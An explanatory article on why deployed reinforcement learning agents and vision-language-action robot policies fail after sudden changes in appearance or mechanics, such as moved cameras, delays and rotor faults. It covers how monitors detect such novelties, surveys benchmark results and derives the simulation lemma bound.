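# How sudden changes in appearance or mechanics make deployed reinforcement learning agents unreliable, and how monitors detect them

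## What counts as a sudden change for a deployed agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) lists applications including board games, video games, recommender systems, industrial heating and cooling, and the control of experimental fusion reactors.

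Most agents trained with deep neural networks learn under one range of conditions and stop learning once they are deployed. A robot's camera may then suddenly start to deliver darker pictures, or the floor may suddenly become slippery. The agent keeps acting in the way that suited the old conditions, and its output may show no sign of a problem. A monitor is a separate program that watches the running agent for such changes and raises an alarm when it detects one.

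### The decision process and the fixed policy

In one task from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds for quick experiments, a wall with a locked yellow door divides a small grid of squares. The agent and a yellow key are on one side, and a green goal square is on the other. The agent has to fetch the key, open the door and walk to the goal, and it earns a reward only when it gets there. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a toolkit that changes the rules of such worlds partway through a run.

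The usual mathematical description of a task like this is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states *s*; here a state records where the agent stands, which way it faces, where the key is and whether the door is locked
- a set of actions *a*, such as turning, stepping forward, picking up an object or using the key
- transition probabilities *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that state *s′* follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*
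- a reward *r* for each step
- a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In practice an agent rarely observes the full state. In the grid, it receives a picture of the squares in front of it, which doesn't show a closed door behind it. A partially observable Markov decision process covers this case by adding observations *o* and their probabilities in each state, *p*(*o* | *s*).

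The agent learns a policy, π(*a* | *o*), which gives the probability of each action for each observation. Many policies also use some memory of earlier observations. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return, which is the average over many runs of the discounted sum *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + … With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at the goal is worth about 0.83 if the agent arrives on the twentieth step and 0.68 if it arrives on the fortieth, so training favours policies that reach the goal in fewer steps. The average covers only runs under training conditions, so how the policy behaves in any other conditions has no effect on its training.

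The standard formulation also assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a similar "closed-world assumption" among system developers, that data in service will come from the same distribution as data in training and testing. In safety-critical work, as Hodge and colleagues explain, someone must approve a documented safety argument before deployment. The test results in that argument describe the policy as tested, so they would gradually stop applying to a policy that kept learning. Freezing the policy avoids this problem, but a frozen policy cannot correct itself when the closed-world assumption fails.

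### A different look or different rules

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one step of interaction into a product of factors. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of a whole step is

*p*(*s*) · *p*(*o* | *s*) · π(*a* | *o*) · *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *p*(*r* | *s*, *a*, *s′*).

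Repainting the yellow door grey without altering its lock is an appearance change. The agent is in the same place, the door is still locked, and the same key fits, but the image the agent receives is different. The second factor, *p*(*o* | *s*), therefore changes, while *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) stays the same. The moves that reached the goal before the repainting would still reach it if the policy still produced them.

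If we now restore the paint and make the yellow key stop working, we get a mechanics change. Before the change, if the agent used the key while facing the locked door, the next state was "door open" with probability 1. After it, the next state is "door locked" with probability 1. So *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) has changed, but *p*(*o* | *s*) has not, because every state looks the same as before. In the *NovGrid* version, a blue key opens the door after the change, so the agent can still solve the task, but not with the yellow key.

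The other factors can change too. The agent may start on the far side of the wall, the reward may change, or engineers may run the policy on hardware with lower numerical precision, which can alter the actions it selects. Research on sudden change has mostly kept the goal and reward fixed and studied changes in observations and transitions.

Both kinds also occur outside grid worlds. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) alter the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. In one version all the cars turn black, and in another they become invisible but keep moving. Both are appearance changes. In a third version the cars freeze in place, which is a change in mechanics. Mass, friction and elasticity are not visible, so changing them alters only the mechanics. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World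 Physical Domains* (2021) gives the example of a new tennis ball that bounces higher than any ball before it.

The division is clear in theory but less clear in practice. Rain blurs a car's camera and also loosens its grip on the road. Repainting the door can also change the mechanics, because in standard MiniGrid a key opens only doors of its own colour. A programmer who edits the door's colour therefore also changes which key fits. The division also depends on what the modeller counts as part of the state. If the state includes the door's colour, repainting puts the agent in a new state and leaves the rule from states to observations intact. The example above treats paint only as part of how the world looks.

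Papers use several names for the same division. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) calls a change in observations a sensory anomaly and a change in the transition function a semantic anomaly. Hodge and colleagues follow it with "sensory shift", as when an agent trained by day is deployed at night, and "semantic shift", as when the friction of a car's tyres changes. "Semantic shift" comes from image classification, where it means a change in the labels, such as a new class of object. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so the term fits only loosely, and "semantic" here refers to the environment's physics and rules.

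The mixed vocabulary has two origins. One is research on open-world novelty. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) recounts that in 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US military, called for proposals for its SAIL-ON programme, which aimed to develop AI systems that act appropriately in novel situations, with a view to military applications. The call defined novelty as anything that violates an agent's assumptions about the world, including other agents. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) calls this definition good but very broad. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) formalised the idea mathematically, with an agent that perceives the world only through a "perceptual operator" from world to observation, which plays much the same role as *p*(*o* | *s*) here. The other origin is image and text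 classification. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) summarises how researchers in that field found that neural networks were often confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data, and began to build detectors to reject such inputs. Work on detection in reinforcement learning came later, and there is still less of it. Nasvytis and colleagues credit the first practical method to Sedlmeier and colleagues.

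### What makes a change a novelty

Zollicoffer and colleagues define novelties as sudden changes in the observations or transition dynamics that occur after training and were not anticipated during it. Under their definition, a novelty is permanent, but the agent may not encounter it immediately. Balloch and colleagues describe the same idea as a transformation of one decision process, *M*, into another, *M′*. The available actions and the size and shape of the observations stay the same, so the old policy still runs in *M′* without a software error.

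A monitor cannot detect a change until the agent encounters its effects. If the yellow key stops working at the first step, there is no evidence of the change until the agent has picked up the key, carried it to the door and tried the lock. Zollicoffer and colleagues therefore measure a detector's delay from the moment the change first becomes observable. That moment varies across several of their changes to the key-and-door task.

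| Change | What alters | Earliest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The door no longer opens, even with the key | Mechanics | The agent tries to open the door |
| The agent can no longer pick up the key | Mechanics | The agent tries to pick it up |
| Every movement action has the opposite effect | Mechanics | The agent first turns |
| Lava appears around the goal | Look and mechanics | The lava comes into view |
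| Empty space replaces the door | Look and mechanics | The gap comes into view |

Chance can lengthen the delay further. Suppose the lock was always sticky, so the right key failed on one try in five even during training. A single failure is then only weak evidence of a change. If nothing had changed, three failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008), so the evidence becomes strong only after several attempts.

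A novelty differs from a one-off anomaly in that it persists. One corrupted camera frame is an anomaly, because the observations are normal again by the next step and the old policy works as well as before. A smudge on the lens is a novelty. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that dust or dirt produces a run of systematic errors instead of scattered random ones, and the run continues until someone cleans the lens. Movement in the environment is not a novelty if the process that generates it stays the same. For example, Wibowo and colleagues describe obstacles that shift by one square at each step under a fixed rule. If the obstacles begin to move two squares at a time, the transition probabilities have changed, and that is a novelty.

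Gradual drift, such as the slow wear of a tyre, does not count as sudden, because no single step divides "before" from "after". Monitors may have to deal with drift as well, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) lists slow environmental shifts among the conditions that a reliable agent must withstand. Researchers who make this distinction do not always apply it strictly. In one of Zollicoffer and colleagues' test cases, gravity in the Atari game Seaquest begins to grow stronger partway through.

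A deliberate attack differs from an accidental change because somebody chooses it to harm the agent's performance. Balloch recalls that researchers searched for a way to beat KataGo, a very strong program for the board game Go, and found a strategy that won 14 games out of 15 without any change to the rules. An attacker can keep searching until something works, and can also look for changes that a monitor misses. Accidental changes, such as a broken lock, are not selected this way, so a monitor's success against them is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker.

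A change can count as a novelty without doing harm. If the door no longer needs a key, a shorter route exists, but a frozen policy keeps fetching the key. Balloch uses the term "nuisance novelties" for changes that leave the best solution the same. The repainted door appears to be one, but it may still disrupt a frozen policy, because the policy responds to images and the image has changed. Whether a change is novel also depends on the agent. *NovelGym* (2024) gives the example of a flipped map, which is novel to an agent that navigates by a fixed layout but perhaps not to one that steers by laser range-finder. Similarly, a robot whose camera records only brightness might receive almost the same image from a yellow door and a pale grey one.

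### Why a fixed policy does not register the change

A policy is a function that returns an output for every input of the right size. A typical policy network for the grid task converts any picture into action probabilities that add up to 1. None of the actions signals that a picture is unfamiliar, and training did not require one that does.

A policy can be as decisive in a changed world as it was in the old one, so its action probabilities don't reliably reveal the change. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared a policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions, with the score their detector computes from the prediction errors of the agent's learned world model. The two were only weakly related at every stage of training, whether or not the detector had flagged a novelty. Rewards are little help either. In the key-and-door task, the agent earns nothing until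 it reaches the goal, so for most of a run it receives the same reward whether the lock works or is broken.

A further difficulty is that an agent's actions help determine what it observes next, whereas an image classifier receives its pictures from outside. Mittag and colleagues regard this difference as the main reason why detection methods for classifiers do not carry over directly to agents. In the example of the door and the dead key, the agent uses the key, the door stays shut, and the next picture shows a locked door and a yellow key in hand. The agent received the same picture in every successful training run, just before the door opened. A policy that has no memory and always takes its most probable action will therefore use the key again, receive the same picture, and continue until time runs out. Each observation is normal on its own, but the transition is abnormal because using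 the key should have opened the door. The policy misses this because it does not compare what happened with what should have happened.

A change can also be undetectable from observations until the agent moves. Wibowo and colleagues construct a case with two positions, left and right. Before the change, the agent starts on the left 70 per cent of the time and its camera is accurate. Afterwards, it starts on the left only 30 per cent of the time and the camera image is mirrored, so that right looks like left. The first image shows "left" in 70 per cent of runs in both cases, so comparing first images can't reveal the change. It can be detected only once the agent moves and the image shifts the wrong way.

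## Why does a change in appearance break a trained policy?

In the mirrored-camera example, an agent on the right sees the image it used to see on the left, so the policy picks the action that suits the left. In many visual failures, the policy likewise picks an action that would be good in a different state.

### From an unfamiliar image to a wrong action

A policy that acts on camera images usually has two parts. An image encoder, *f*, converts the image *o* into a list of numbers, *z* = *f*(*o*). The rest of the network, *g*, converts *z* into an action, often using readings from the robot's joints as well. Training adjusts both parts together, so certain values of *z* come to represent "mug to the left of the gripper" and others "mug in the gripper". The network learns these meanings only from training images, which do not determine the values an unfamiliar image should produce.

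Suppose a robot arm uses a camera to pick up a mug, and someone knocks the camera. The mug has not moved, but it now appears further left in the image. The encoder produces values close to those it produced in training when the mug was further left. The rest of the network outputs the correct movement for that position, so the gripper misses the mug.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, explain the geometry. The picture shows the scene from the camera's position, but the arm needs its movement in coordinates fixed to its own base. If Δ*p*_c is the movement as seen from the camera, the arm has to make the movement

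Δ*p*_b = *R* Δ*p*_c,

where *R* is the rotation between the two sets of coordinates. The policy does not receive *R* as an input, so training builds the value for the training camera into the network's weights. If the camera then swings 15 degrees around the robot's base, a policy that still applies the old rotation moves the arm 15 degrees off course. A 20-centimetre reach would end about 5 centimetres to one side. New pictures allow some correction along the way, but every correction has the same rotation error.

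The first mistake makes the next one more likely. After a missed grasp, the gripper is in a place that successful training runs seldom reached, so both the viewpoint and the arm's position in the next picture are unusual. The encoder's output moves further from the values that the rest of the network learned to use, and the next action is likely to be worse.

Researchers first measured the effect in games and simple simulations. In 2018 Shani Gamrian and Yoav Goldberg trained agents on the Atari game Breakout and then added a few lines or shapes to the background. The agents failed completely, and training from scratch was faster than adapting them. The Distracting Control Suite (2021) added video backgrounds, colour changes and camera movement to simulated control tasks. The reinforcement learning methods of the time did poorly on it, and combining distractions hurt performance more than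 their separate effects would suggest.

Most recent measurements come from vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are built on a vision-language model and turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most VLA policies learn by imitation, meaning they are trained to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations, without any reward. The results are still relevant to reinforcement learning agents, whose encoders also learn from a limited range of images. However, a reinforcement learning agent practises in the situations that its own mistakes lead to, whereas demonstrations mostly show runs that went well. Reinforcement learning should therefore help a policy recover from errors more than it helps with unfamiliar images.

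Measurements of VLA encoders fit the first step of this account. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) measures how far a changed set-up shifts the encoder's output for wrist-camera images. For four policies, ranking set-ups by the size of this shift also ranked them by their change in success. The measure missed failures with physical causes.

### Losses when the change is present from the start

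LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests ten policies that succeed on 76 to 98% of these tasks, varying seven things: camera viewpoint, lighting, background textures, image noise, the arm's starting pose, the layout of objects and the wording of the instruction. Each change was in place before the first action. Only the first four are appearance changes, since a new starting pose or layout puts the agent in a different state.

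Changes to camera viewpoint and starting pose caused the largest losses. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but while some settings tilt the camera by only 2 degrees, others double its distance or move it far around the scene. An average over these settings therefore combines small and large changes.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports later results on the same benchmark, including those of the paper's own policy, w²VLA. The table shows success rates in per cent. The first four rows come from Fei and colleagues and the last two from Tsagkas and colleagues.

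| Policy | Training | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Imitation | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | Imitation | 95.3 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 76.8 | 49.9 |
| π0 | Imitation | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 97.5 | 55.2 | 31.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 |
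| π0.5 | Imitation | 96.9 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 96.1 | 86.7 |
| w²VLA | Imitation | 88.6 | 9.8 | 59.9 | 87.0 | 88.1 |

A policy can be robust to one visual change but not to another. w²VLA loses 1.6 percentage points when the lighting changes and 78.8 when the camera is moved. It uses a map of where the target object appears in the picture and learns to convert that position into a movement. Moving the camera changes the object's position in the picture, while dimming the light does not. In this test, Tsagkas and colleagues supplied the object's exact outline from the simulator, so the policy had the right location in the picture but still moved the arm to the wrong place.

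The wrist camera accounts for part of the unevenness. It moves with the gripper, so a knock to the outside camera does not change its view. The version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeds far less often when the outside camera moves. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's picture with a black frame, three policies still succeeded on 43 to 67% of tasks. Success fell almost to zero when both pictures were black.

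This protection also makes policies depend on the wrist camera's position. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that shifting the wrist camera by 3 centimetres can halve a policy's success rate. On long tasks, π0.5 had an average success rate of 49.0% when they moved the outside camera and 28.6% when they moved the wrist camera. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, turning the wrist camera by 10 degrees reduced π0.5's successes by about 40% but barely affected two other policies.

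More varied training data recovered much but not all of the loss. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera and from 78.6% to 89.3% with image noise, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. The retraining data came from the same automated procedure as the test conditions, so these gains apply to kinds of change that the engineers had anticipated. When the researchers applied two changes at once, success was lower than expected from their separate effects, as in the Distracting Control Suite.

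### How losses grow with the strength of the change

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven imitation-trained policies on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 22 kinds of perturbation, each at three strengths. Each policy completed 13,400 runs, 200 of them unperturbed. Each perturbed run had one perturbation at one strength, and the paper does not specify when in the run it began. Success rates fell from 79–97% without a perturbation to 40–63% with one.

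Occlusion did the most damage on average. A mask that hid 10, 20 or 40% of the picture left policies with about a third of their unperturbed success, and none kept more than 44%. Motion blur was less harmful on average, but its effect varied much more. π0.5 kept 67% of its unperturbed success under slight blur, 36% under medium and 0.5% under strong. Another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at all three strengths.

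Some perturbations affected the robot's movements or surroundings instead of its inputs. A delay of five steps between choosing an action and carrying it out left policies with 16 to 45% of their unperturbed success, because the arm made movements that suited an earlier position. Randomly dropping commands did less harm than delay for every policy, even though the strongest setting dropped one command in five. Changing the mass and friction of objects by up to a factor of two in either direction left policies with about 70% of their unperturbed success on average. For π0.5, larger changes in mass and friction did no more harm than small ones.

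The overall drop probably overstates the harm done by the perturbations. Saving images as high-quality JPEG files, a change that people would barely notice, lowered π0.5's success rate from 97% to 74.5%. The mildest change in brightness lowered it to 74%, whereas Tsagkas and colleagues report that π0.5 lost less than one point when the lighting changed. Adding one irrelevant object to the table reduced success to 75.5%, yet adding five left it at 93%. A loss of more than 20 points from almost any change suggests that something else in the test set-up also differed between perturbed and unperturbed runs. Comparing different strengths of the same perturbation avoids most of this problem. π0.5's success rate fell from 65% under slight blur to 0.5% under strong blur, which a fixed difference in set-up cannot explain. The result for mass and friction, however, is hard to distinguish from the loss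 that trivial changes cause.

### When the change arrives mid-task

A deployed agent often encounters a sudden change partway through a task, when its arm is already moving. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with 8,000 pairs of runs for each of 14 pretrained policies. Both runs in a pair have the same actions until the gripper comes near the relevant object. Then one run continues undisturbed, while the other has a single lasting change, such as a shifted camera, different lighting or a moved target.

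The change lowered success by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. Of the cases a policy completed undisturbed, 21 to 56% failed after the change. Sensitivity was again uneven. The X-VLA policy lost 43.0 points under camera shifts and sensor noise, but only 1.2 under new lighting, new colours and clutter. The success rate of another policy, Fast-WAM, fell from 43.4% to 0.3% under sensor noise.

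Using new pictures more often did not eliminate these losses. Many robot policies choose a short batch of actions and carry out several before they use another picture, so the arm may react late, continuing with movements chosen before the change. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of actions between pictures on 800 of the pairs, and success was lower with the change than without it at every setting.

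*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) separates the effect of a change in the environment from the effect of its timing. It uses CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot carries out five instructions in a row. Each case is run three times: without a change, with the change in place when an instruction begins, and with the same change arriving while the arm is moving. Across ten released policies, a visual change lowered performance by 5.4 points less when it arrived mid-motion than when it was there from the start.

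The likely reason is that an arm close to the block has less of the task left to get wrong. When Pakdamansavoji reset the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but kept the changed appearance, the advantage disappeared for every policy. Even when a policy completed the interrupted instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next one after a change. Tests that impose a visual change from the first step, such as LIBERO-Plus, may therefore overstate the harm to a movement already under way. They are a better guide to the tasks that follow, which the agent begins under the changed conditions.

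Success rates do not capture every kind of harm. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of frozen and black camera pictures on the VLA policies π0.5 and GR00T. Success could be similarly low under both faults, but a frozen picture led to more extreme joint movements, while a black picture after the gripper had closed could lead to more dropped objects. In trials on a real robot, some runs completed the task but involved unintended contact.

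### What reinforcement learning changes

If reinforcement learning mainly helps a policy recover from its own errors, it should improve the execution of movements more than visual robustness. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) reports this pattern. VLA policies fine-tuned by reinforcement learning did better than those fine-tuned on demonstrations in tests of execution and of understanding the task, but the two groups were about equally robust to visual changes. The table above is consistent with this, since RIPT-VLA does no better than OpenVLA-OFT when the camera moves.

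*What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) reports results for a policy fine-tuned to handle camera movement. The training used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on views rotated by up to 20 degrees. The policy succeeded in 71% of runs within that range, 27.9% at 24 degrees and 20.6% at 28 degrees. The 71% is an average over the whole range, so success may already have been lower near 20 degrees. Even so, the policy failed in most runs when the view was rotated just 4 degrees beyond the training range.

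Adding a two-part training objective then raised success to 38.3% at 24 degrees and 32.9% at 28 degrees, with almost no change inside the training range. One part pushed the policy to act the same way when only the viewpoint differed, and the other pushed it to respond when the task differed.

### Whether the fault lies in spatial representation

The large losses from moved cameras led Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, to a specific claim. They argue that a new viewpoint mainly disrupts the encoder's representation of space, while the rest of the policy remains competent. To test this, they froze π0.5 and inserted one small correction after the encoder. It replaces each set of image features *F* with

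(1 + γ) ⊙ *F* + β,

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. γ and β are lists of 2,048 numbers each and are the same for every picture. The researchers trained only these 4,096 numbers, using one demonstration per task in the new conditions. Success from new viewpoints rose from 48.5 to 87.1%. A larger adjustment inside the encoder, with 4.7 million parameters, reached 90.8%. Adjusting 467 million parameters across the policy gave almost the same result, 90.3%.

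Such a small correction could hardly have taught the policy to handle objects, so most of the skill must have survived the change of viewpoint. The experiment is weaker evidence about which part of the network failed, because the correction was trained on demonstrated actions and could also have compensated for errors in later parts. In w²VLA, for example, the location in the picture was exact, and the failure came from converting it into a movement. Both cases involve a mismatch between the picture's coordinates and the arm's, but which part of the network is responsible may depend on the design.

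Heo and colleagues tested more cleanly whether the skill survives, because they left the policy unchanged and altered only its input. A separate network redraws each picture as the training camera would have seen it. For the simulated tests, they fine-tuned this network on images from many viewpoints, without any robot actions. Under the largest shifts of the outside camera, success with π0.5 rose from 45.0% to 92.5%. On long tasks with a moved wrist camera, average success rose from 28.6% to 88.6%.

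These repairs need information that may be missing after a sudden change. The correction that Li, Zhang and colleagues trained needs new demonstrations, and someone first has to notice that the camera has moved. The redrawing method needs the positions of both the old and new cameras. In trials with handheld cameras, Heo and colleagues got the new position from printed markers on the table.

Li, Jiang and colleagues avoid this requirement by training the policy to estimate the camera's rotation from the picture. The policy predicts a movement in the camera's coordinates, and a fixed calculation converts that movement to the arm's coordinates. After training on demonstrations from five viewpoints, they tested this on a real arm. When they turned the test cameras by 15 degrees, ordinary π0 fell from 63.3% to 16.0%. The modified policy did better but still fell from 79.0% to 29.3%.

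Another approach prepares the policy before deployment. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes imitation training on pairs of pictures that show the same moment from two viewpoints, with an extra training term that pushes the policy to predict the same movement for both. The policy succeeded on 87.2% of the LIBERO-Plus camera tests, 12.5 percentage points more than a policy trained on an ordinary mixture of views. With the pairs shuffled so that they no longer matched, success fell to 25.8%, so the gain depended on correct pairing and not just on seeing more pictures.

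The evidence supports the spatial explanation for moved cameras but does not establish what causes other visual failures. Without any repair, π0.5 succeeded on 93 to 96% of tasks under the lighting, texture and noise changes that Li, Zhang and colleagues used, so those tests could show little improvement. Heavy blur and occlusion remove information from the picture that no adjustment of coordinates can restore. Long tasks remained harder, with 77.5% success from new viewpoints even after the larger adjustment.

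Failures after a change in starting pose are also hard to explain this way. The camera stays where it was, yet retraining on varied data barely improved OpenVLA-OFT. Fei and colleagues also found that several policies performed well with extra objects in the scene but failed when the target object was moved. They conclude that these policies had learned where objects usually are, which suggests that some failures come from memorised movements and not only from a misaligned view. Not all policies have this problem, since π0.5 succeeded on 76.6% of tasks with a new starting pose.

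### Changed pages and pop-ups

Changes in appearance can also disrupt computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, lists harmless variations that can cause this, including pop-ups, translated pages, layouts that adapt to the screen, and A/B tests, in which a site shows different versions to different visitors. An agent that has learned to click at a certain position may press the wrong button after a redesign. A robot arm fails in a similar way when it reaches for the place where an object used to be, but the robot results do not indicate how often this happens on websites.

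Some changes to an interface's appearance also alter how the program responds. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark of interface disturbances, includes web pages that reveal extra navigation options when the pointer hovers over an element. A pop-up that covers a button also intercepts clicks meant for that button.

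## Why does a change in the world's mechanics break a trained policy?

Some changes in mechanics are visible, such as a pop-up that intercepts clicks. But when a floor becomes slippery, a motor weakens or commands start to arrive late, the agent's actions have different effects, while every image and sensor reading may still resemble those from training.

A quadrotor drone hovers when each of its four rotors carries a quarter of its weight, so a policy trained on a healthy drone learns to command equal thrust from all four. If a fault limits one rotor to 70% of the commanded thrust, total thrust falls to 92.5% of the drone's weight, and the drone sinks and tips towards the weak rotor. Ordinary turns produced similar tilts in training. The policy responds with a correction sized for four healthy rotors, and the weak rotor again delivers too little thrust.

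Such errors are not always serious. If the drone is still tilted at the next observation, the policy commands a further correction, and this feedback can compensate for a mild fault. Feedback fails when errors grow faster than the policy reduces them. It also doesn't help when a rule no longer holds, such as when the yellow key stops opening the door.

### How delay turns corrections into errors

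Delay has several sources. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) lists the time needed to collect and send observations, to compute an action, and to transmit and carry it out. If commands take τ steps to arrive, the next state depends on an old action. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), writes this as

*s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋τ).

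In a simplified balancing task, a pole stands on a cart, and its tilt in degrees is *x*. Without a push, the tilt grows by 20% per step. A push *a* adds *a* degrees to the tilt, so *x*ₜ₊₁ = 1.2*x*ₜ + *a*ₜ. The policy has learned to push with *a*ₜ = −1.2*x*ₜ, which brings the pole upright in one step. The mechanics then change so that every push arrives one step late.

| Step | Tilt | Push the policy chooses | Push that takes effect |
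|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.20 | none |
| 1 | 1.20 | −1.44 | −1.20 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.29 | −1.44 |
| 3 | −1.15 | +1.38 | −0.29 |
| 4 | −1.67 | +2.00 | +1.38 |
| 5 | −0.62 | +0.75 | +2.00 |
| 6 | 1.26 | −1.51 | +0.75 |
| 7 | 2.26 | −2.71 | −1.51 |

Each push would have been correct one step earlier, but it arrives late. At step 2 the pole is almost upright and needs only a slight push. It gets the push chosen for a tilt of 1.20 degrees, which throws it over to the other side. At step 3 the pole already leans that way, and the late push drives it further. The swings keep growing, with peaks of 1.2, 1.7, 2.3, 3.0 and 3.8 degrees, until the pole falls.

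Pushes a third as strong would still steady the pole over several steps despite the delay, but training did not favor them because strong pushes worked immediately. A policy without memory also lacks some of the information it needs, because the next tilt now depends on a push that has been chosen but has not yet taken effect, and the observation does not include that push.

Late observations cause similar trouble. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) compares versions of Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model. A version that received several recent observations together did much worse when delays grew longer than in training, while one that modelled the delays remained stable. Engineers can also make the delay constant by holding back every action until the longest possible delay has passed, but they need to know that maximum in advance, and the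 agent reacts slowly even when the connection is fast.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that delay cut the score by about two-thirds on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must balance as it jumps, because a late action makes the robot fall rather than just slow down. In a separate test on a simulated humanoid, the two policies with the highest task scores stayed upright in only about a quarter of runs with delayed commands. Delay also worsens the performance of robot arms, as the LIBERO-MOR results showed, but a late movement more often causes a missed grasp than a fall.

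### How much a small change can cost

The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on how much a change in mechanics can alter a fixed policy's expected return. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 to study how errors in a learned model affect an agent's estimates, but it also applies when the world changes after training.

Let *P*₀(*s′* | *s*) be the probability that the policy moves from state *s* to state *s′* before the change, and *P*₁(*s′* | *s*) the same probability afterwards. The L1 distance between them is the sum of |*P*₀(*s′* | *s*) − *P*₁(*s′* | *s*)| over all next states. It is 0 if the probabilities are unchanged and 2 if no next state is possible both before and after the change. Suppose the distance is at most *e* in every state, and the rewards are unchanged and lie between 0 and *R*.

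The value of a state, *V*(*s*), is the expected return from that state onwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

*V*₀(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + γ Σ *P*₀(*s′* | *s*) *V*₀(*s′*).

The same equation holds after the change, with *P*₁ and *V*₁. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward, and the rest rearranges to

*V*₀(*s*) − *V*₁(*s*) = γ Σ *P*₀(*s′* | *s*) [*V*₀(*s′*) − *V*₁(*s′*)] + γ Σ [*P*₀(*s′* | *s*) − *P*₁(*s′* | *s*)] *V*₁(*s′*).

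Let *D* be the largest difference in value over all states. The sum containing *V*₀ − *V*₁ is a weighted average of these differences, so it is at most *D*.

The remaining sum is the cost of one changed step. Values lie between 0 and *R*/(1 − γ), the return from earning *R* forever. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so their differences add up to 0, and subtracting the same constant from every value leaves the sum unchanged. If that constant is the midpoint, *R*/(2(1 − γ)), no value is then further than the midpoint from zero, and the sum is at most *eR*/(2(1 − γ)). Therefore

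*D* ≤ γ*D* + γ*Re* / (2(1 − γ)), which gives *D* ≤ γ*Re* / (2(1 − γ)²).

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much a single wrong transition can reduce value, and the other reflects how these losses accumulate over time.

Consider an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99. Its value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. After a change, it has a 1% chance per step of failing permanently and earning nothing more. The probability of carrying on falls by 0.01 and the probability of failure rises by 0.01, so *e* = 0.02. The lemma limits the loss to

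0.99 × 1 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.01²) = 99.

The new value satisfies *V*₁ = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × *V*₁, so it is 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25. A fault visible in only 1 step out of 100 therefore roughly halves the expected return. With γ = 0.9, the same fault would lower the value only from 10 to about 9.2, because rewards far in the future add little to it.

The true loss is about half of what the lemma allows. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the gap to the way errors accumulate in the proof. The proof allows the full 1% to go wrong at each step, although an agent that has already failed cannot fail again. They instead track the probability on which the two worlds still agree, which is at least (1 − *e*/2)*ᵗ* after *t* steps. With unchanged rewards between 0 and 1, this gives a limit of

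1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *e*/2)).

In the example, the limit is 49.75, which equals the actual loss. Lobel and Parr use this pair of worlds, one with permanent failure and one without, to prove that no tighter general limit exists.

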